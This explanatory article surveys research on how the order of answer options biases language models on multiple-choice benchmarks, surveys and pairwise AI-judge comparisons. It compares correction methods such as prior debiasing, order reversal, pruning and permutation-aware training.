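The flip rate is the share of questions on which reordering the options changes the content of the option the model chooses. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model chooses among the labels on those questions only. It is the standard deviation of the labels' shares of the model's choices.

If the model picks the same content in all four orderings of a four-option question, that content appears once each at A, B, C and D. The question then adds one answer to every label and cannot make the shares uneven. The radiator question, which Phi-3-mini answered with A in all four orderings, adds four answers to A and none to the other labels. Any unevenness must therefore come from questions on which the model picks different content when the order changes.

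Suppose a model's answers never flip on 80% of the questions on a test and are spread evenly over four labels there, while the other 20% always get the answer A. Then A receives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% of all answers, and the other labels receive 20% each. The bias score, which is the standard deviation of these shares, is 8.7 points. Among the flipping questions alone, the standard deviation is 43.3 points, and 0.2 × 43.3 = 8.7. A second model could flip on half of the questions but give A only 55% of those answers and each other label 15%. It would have the same overall shares and bias score, although its answers depend on the order for 50% of the questions instead of 20%.

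The flips and the skew have different correlates, and each of the 2023 explanations accounts for one of them. The flips fit Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture about uncertainty, because they clustered on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. The skew fits Zheng and colleagues' account, because the flipping answers leaned towards labels with higher probability in PriDe's prior, and dividing out that prior reduced the skew. Dividing out the same prior with its letters scrambled increased the skew.

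These tests don't settle whether models prefer certain letters or certain positions, because A always came first. They also don't prove that uncertainty causes the flips. The four cyclic orderings miss some flips. On the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orderings, the average flip rate was 37.7% with the cyclic orderings and 47.2% with the full set.

### Dividing out the prior or combining two orders

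Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method from *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The tester asks each question twice, once with the options in reverse order, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option's text and chooses the option with the largest product. In Wei and colleagues' tests, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six benchmarks.

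The comparison covers benchmarks with four or ten options. A rank reversal occurs when two models swap places on a benchmark as the order of the options changes. A question is consistently wrong when the model picks the same wrong answer, wherever it appears, in every cyclic ordering of the options.

| Method | Placement range (points) | Model pairs with a rank reversal | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in consistently wrong answers (points) |
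|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal method perform about equally well on placement range, but the reversal method also removed about a third of the flips, and with them some of the rank reversals. PriDe left the rank reversals in place and barely changed the flip rate, since it stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping but caused another 2.7% to start. It did change where the flipping answers landed. The share on the model's favoured label fell from 34.9% to 22.8%, close to the 25% expected with four options.

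Reversing the option order removes only part of the label preference. With four options, reversal moves an answer from A to D or from B to C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out. A preference for the two outer labels over the two inner ones does not cancel, because an answer at A moves to D, which is also an outer label. On four-option benchmarks, about half of a typical model's label preference remained. PriDe can remove this part too, which helps explain why using both methods gives the narrowest placement range. The combination would take about 2.1 runs per four-option question.

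The 6.2-point rise in consistently wrong answers is less worrying because accuracy also rose. Most of the questions that became consistently wrong had been right in some orders and wrong in others. Nearly two in five had already been wrong in every cyclic ordering, with the model switching between wrong options. In nine cases out of ten, the model settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often. Treating stability as a sign of correctness is risky, because a larger share of the stable answers are wrong after this correction.

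A majority vote extends the same idea to models whose probabilities aren't available. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked each question in ten orders and took the most common answer. The two corrections they tried, including this one, improved accuracy by up to 8 points. As Ok and colleagues point out, a vote over a fixed set of orderings has a flip rate of zero by construction, because it returns one answer per question. The vote therefore has to be judged by its accuracy. If a model prefers the same wrong option in most orders, the vote will return that option every time.

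### Changing the model

Developers with access to a model's weights can try to remove the bias at its source. In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of 32 questions and compared the model's internal activations when it answered correctly and when it answered wrongly. They then set to zero the final-layer parameters that responded most strongly to the difference. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 52.3% to 56.7% but left Mistral-7B's almost unchanged, at 67.2% compared with 67.4% before.

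Part of Llama-3's problem may have been the first-token readout used to produce those scores. When Choi and colleagues instead matched the model's written reply to the options, the unpruned model scored 65.7%, a larger gain than pruning gave. For Mistral, however, the written replies scored lower, at 55.2%, so changing the readout doesn't help every model either.

Another approach is to train the model to choose the same answer however the options are ordered. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. The adapted version, PA-GRPO, groups the answers to five orderings of a question (the four cyclic orderings and the reverse of the original). An answer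 gains a point if it is correct and loses one if it is not. It also gains or loses a point depending on whether it matches the group's most common choice. Small rewards also apply for length and format.

Qwen3-8B answered each GPQA question in all 24 orderings of its options. After training with a reward for agreement, the average share of orderings that produced the model's most common choice rose from 48.2% to 72.4%. Ordinary GRPO, which lacks that reward, reached 63.2%, so training on multiple-choice questions accounted for more than half of the improvement. The reward made almost no difference for the larger Qwen3-32B, which reached 75.1% with it and 74.3% without it.

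The scoring rule also gives the same score to a wrong answer that matches the majority and a right answer that doesn't, since each gains one point and loses one. This could teach a model to be consistently wrong, but it does not seem to have done so here. The share of questions on which Qwen3-8B's most common choice was correct rose from 30.4% to 56.7%, compared with 43.8% under ordinary GRPO.

PriDe did surprisingly well in the same tests, raising Qwen3-32B's agreement from 59.9% to 73.1% without any training. This need not contradict Ok and colleagues' finding that PriDe does not change the flip rate, because a question counts as a flip whether 12 or 20 of its 24 orderings agree.

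### Changing the prompt

Telling a model to ignore the order did not reduce the bias when Zheng and colleagues tried it in 2023. They told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them "fairly and without bias". RStd rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge.

Choi and colleagues had more success adding an "I don't know" option. They reasoned that the bias is strongest when a model is wrong, so an option for expressing uncertainty might help. When they had access to the model's probabilities, they ignored the extra option and took the most probable of the others. The method also works without that access. Claude 3 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, rose from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge, though its score on a corrected version of MMLU fell slightly, from 52.1% to 51.7%.

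Nowak and colleagues applied the method from their random-word test to real benchmarks, marking every option with the same dash and having the model answer with the option's full text. A small language model matched each reply to the closest option, so the wording didn't need to be exact. The method takes one run per question and about 3% more computing, and it doesn't require access to probabilities. Across 13 open models and five benchmarks, it cut the variance in accuracy between positions of the correct option to about a third of its original value, so the standard deviation fell by roughly 40%.

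That average probably overstates how well the method works. On four of the five benchmarks, models reading ordinary letters could again copy the correct option's position from the solved examples. On GPQA, where the researchers left the examples unchanged, the variance fell by only about half. On MMLU-Pro, it did not fall on average. Dashes remove the letters, but the options still have to appear in some order.

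## What does this mean for benchmark scores and for AI judges?

Option order has little effect on the average score on a large benchmark if the correct answers are spread evenly over the labels. It matters more on short tests and in close rankings, and most when a question has no right answer or when each choice counts, as when developers train a model on another model's verdicts.

### What a balanced answer key repairs

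An answer key is balanced if each label holds the correct option equally often. Li and colleagues note that the published MMLU has its correct answers in random positions to balance the key. A model that answers A whenever it is unsure then gets about a quarter of those questions right, as does a model that falls back on D.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) shows the benefit clearly. The study tested 11 open models on MMLU in its original order and then in four versions, with every correct option at A, B, C or D. The last column below averages the four placements.

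| Zero-shot MMLU, % correct | Original order | Correct option at A | at B | at C | at D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-2-70b | 65.4 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Yi-34b | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

Llama-2-7b had the lowest score of the 11 models in the original order and the highest when the correct option was always at A. The averages are close to the original scores, so a balanced answer key removes most of this distortion.

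A balanced key doesn't stop individual answers from changing, and those changes can still reorder models with similar scores. Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the options at random in three MMLU subjects, after checking by hand that no option referred to another. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6b lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while Llama-2-13b-chat gained 6.0 points and rose from ninth to fifth. The top two kept their ranks. The paper's headline figure, a shift of up to eight places, also covers other changes, such as new label symbols and scoring methods. The three subjects have only about 300 questions in total, and most of the models scored between 28% and 40%, so a small change in score could easily move a model several places.

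The effect of a shuffle depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose a model answers A on 20% of the questions whatever the options say. After a random shuffle it gets a quarter of those right on average, but the exact number is a matter of luck. On a test of N questions, the standard deviation this adds to the score is

√(0.2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / N)

This comes to 0.16 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and 1.4 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. If two such models guess on different questions, the gap between their GPQA Diamond scores has a standard deviation of 1.9 points from the shuffle alone, so reshuffling could reverse a lead of a point or two. A lead that small is weak evidence that one model is better anyway, because having only 198 questions adds even more uncertainty than the shuffle does.

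Testing software also affects how much order matters. In 2024, the LM Evaluation Harness, a popular open-source program for running benchmarks, used the first-token readout for MMLU. Alzahrani and colleagues compared three methods and found that this one gave the highest accuracy but also the most selection bias. Another method shows the model one option at a time and compares the probabilities it assigns to each option's text. Order can't affect the result, but models tend to score poorly. Alzahrani and colleagues recommended a compromise that shows the whole list and then scores the text of each option. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

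### When a model writes the test

Developers and teachers increasingly use language models to write multiple-choice questions, and the correct answers are often spread unevenly across the options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* tested ten text models and five models that also take images, using school subjects, news articles and pictures. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely.

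The habit seems to start before the model writes any options. While a model was still writing the question, probes on its activations could predict the position of the correct answer better than chance. Changing those activations in Llama-3.2-3B moved the correct answer from A to B in up to 22% of cases.

An uneven answer key raises the scores of models whose bias matches it. If 40% of the correct answers are at B, a model that always answers B scores 40% without any knowledge. Telling the model that writes the options to balance the key made the key more even. Reasoning models such as Gemini 3 Pro came close to a perfect balance on two of the three tasks, but smaller models still struggled. It is simpler and more reliable to shuffle the options with ordinary software after the model has written them.

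### Questions with no right answer

Surveys ask about people's traits or opinions, so a language model often has no knowledge that could outweigh its preference for a label. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and recorded the probability of each label. All the models favoured A to some extent, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

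The researchers then averaged each model's answers over many orderings. On a benchmark, this removes the bias caused by option order and leaves the model's knowledge, but on the census questions it left very little. Base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, came close to choosing every answer equally often, whatever the question. For example, most people in the census say they have not given birth in the past year, but the base models' averaged answers were close to an even split. Chat models' answers were less even but generally no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

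This casts doubt on studies that use surveys to find out whose views a model shares. A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models' opinions best matched those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that those groups had the most evenly spread answers in that survey.

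Newer models do have some stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, with different expected returns and levels of risk. They showed each pair in both orders. For seven open models, they reported how often the model chose the same label both times, which means that the order decided which portfolio it got:

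| Type of choice | Same label chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| The model's estimated preferences rate both equally | 42% |

A flip may show indifference rather than a mistake, since either choice is fine when two portfolios are equally good. The zero in the first row supports this reading, because order never led a model to choose the plainly worse portfolio in 1,260 comparisons.

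But indifference doesn't explain why a model keeps choosing the same label. When A and B were the same portfolio, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 gave nearly all their probability to one label instead of dividing it. This is harmless in a single choice, but over thousands of close choices it would give an advantage to whoever arranges the list, such as a shop that sells to customers' AI agents. The 14% in the second row is also harder to dismiss, because the models did have measurable preferences between return and risk.

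Like PriDe, Buchanan and Foster used the different orders to separate a model's preference for a label from its preference for the content. They took the log-odds of answering A (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's) in each order. Half the difference between the two values is the preference between the portfolios, and half the sum is the preference for the label A.

Chain of thought made the bias worse in this setting. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and estimated each model's preference for A in log-odds. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3-8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so a preference for A became a stronger preference for B. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios themselves, but the size of the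 bias grew by a larger factor in all four.

On MMLU, chain of thought reduced the bias in most of the models that Li and colleagues tested. One likely reason for the difference is that MMLU questions have right answers, which reasoning can help a model find. On a matter of taste, the model may just write a justification for the option it already favoured. Nobody has yet shown whether this also happens in large reasoning models.

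### Judges that compare two answers

A pairwise judge is a language model asked which of two answers is better. Developers use them to rank chatbots and produce training data because human ratings are slow and expensive. In effect, the judge answers a two-option question, often one without a clear right answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, used GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges to compare Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with two other models on their answers to 80 questions. They ran each comparison twice, once with each model's answer first.

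| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

When comparing two answers, GPT-4 favoured the first and ChatGPT the second, although the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect their judgement. Order affected GPT-4's judgements much less when one answer came from Alpaca-13B, which was clearly weaker than the other model. It also had less effect when GPT-4 had given the two answers very different scores.

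The prompt called the first answer "Assistant 1" and the second "Assistant 2", so swapping the answers changed both their place and their label. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 preferred the first place or the name "Assistant 1". Placement tests that always list A first have the same ambiguity.

Studies of AI judges often report one of two measures, which can give very different impressions. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls them position consistency (how often a judge picks the same answer after the two answers are swapped) and preference fairness (how far it favours one position).

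In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured position bias in 21 AI judges. They showed the judges 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, which includes human verdicts, with each pair in both orders. A judge with no position bias would choose the answer shown first 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4, while GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.5 and Qwen3 8B 19.2. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three judges that reason before answering (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2) would all be within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8.

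Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again with the answers in the same order. This doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. A test can also hide position bias if it lists the better answer in one position more often than the other. RewardBench, another test for judges, originally listed the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the order before using it.

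A judge with only a small average preference for one position can also change its verdict on many pairs when their order is swapped. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect formal proof. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first, 69.7% when it came second, and in both orders on 59.8% of pairs. It therefore chose the first proof in both orders on 25.2% of pairs (85.0 minus 59.8) and the second in both orders on 9.9% (69.7 minus 59.8). Its verdict changed on 35.1% of pairs, but the two kinds of change partly cancel out, so by Norman and colleagues' measure it was only about 7.7 points from an even split. Some of the changes may be random variation between calls. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built to write proofs, was affected far more by order and was right 94.9% of the time with the correct proof first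 and 9.8% with it second.

The bias of one judge can also vary from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 affected pairs in the same test. A judge that shows little order bias on one benchmark therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on a different kind of text.

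Most flips seem to happen when the two answers are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, on pairs of texts with known human rankings and found position bias mostly in pairs with similar rankings. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results and with the portfolio choices. The paper concludes that the usual bias measure "overstates the damage". Position bias should therefore matter less when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but developers often use judges to compare two versions of the same model, where most pairs are close.

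Asking a judge to reason before answering doesn't reliably reduce position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when pairwise judges answered without chain of thought.

### Random order or both orders?

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs and splits the other 80% evenly between two equally good models. If one model's answer is always shown first, that model wins 20% + 40% = 60% of the comparisons and the other wins 40%. Randomizing the order gives each model the correct 50% on average, but a fifth of the verdicts still contain no information about quality.

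Those verdicts also make real differences look smaller. If the first model wins 70% of the pairs that the judge decides on quality, its overall win rate in random order is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%.

Running both orders shows which verdicts to ignore. In this example, the judge's verdict changes with the order on 20% of pairs, which the tester counts as ties. The better model wins 56% of all pairs and loses 24%, so it wins 70% of the pairs that are not ties. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as the judge and records a win only if the same answer wins in both orders.

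Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls to the judge, and for an average win rate it is sometimes better to use those calls on more pairs. With 1,000 calls, a tester could judge 1,000 pairs once each, with the answers in random order, or 500 pairs in both orders. If each tie counts as half a win, both methods give 66% on average in the example. The standard error is about 1.5 points for the 1,000 pairs and 1.9 points for the 500, so judging more pairs is better if more are available. If the test has a fixed set of questions, it is worth judging both orders. Wang and colleagues compared six GPT-4 judgements of each pair in one order with three in each order. Agreement with human verdicts was 60.9% for the first method and 62.5% for the second, a difference of about one verdict on the 80 questions.

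Averages can be enough for a leaderboard. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares AI coding agents side by side, used the same arithmetic as the portfolio study to separate quality from order, and found that order had only a secondary effect on its overall results.

Training data is different, because a model learns from each verdict separately. Developers often train models on pairs in which a judge has marked one answer as better. A fifth of the example judge's verdicts are uninformative, and with random order half of those would favour the worse answer by chance, so about 10% of the labels would be wrong. These errors weaken the training signal but don't bias it. A fixed order does more harm because, if one model's answers always come first, all of the uninformative labels favour that model. Training may then reward its style or length as though they were signs of quality.

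Judging each pair in both orders and dropping the contradictory verdicts would remove these labels, but it may also remove a lot of data. In *WARP* (2026), which counted contradictory verdicts as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 46%. *WARP* treats a high tie rate as a sign of strong position bias. But the same model was within 0.8 points of an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, so many of those ties may reflect answers that were hard to tell apart. If those pairs were dropped, the new model would learn mainly from pairs in which the better answer was obvious.
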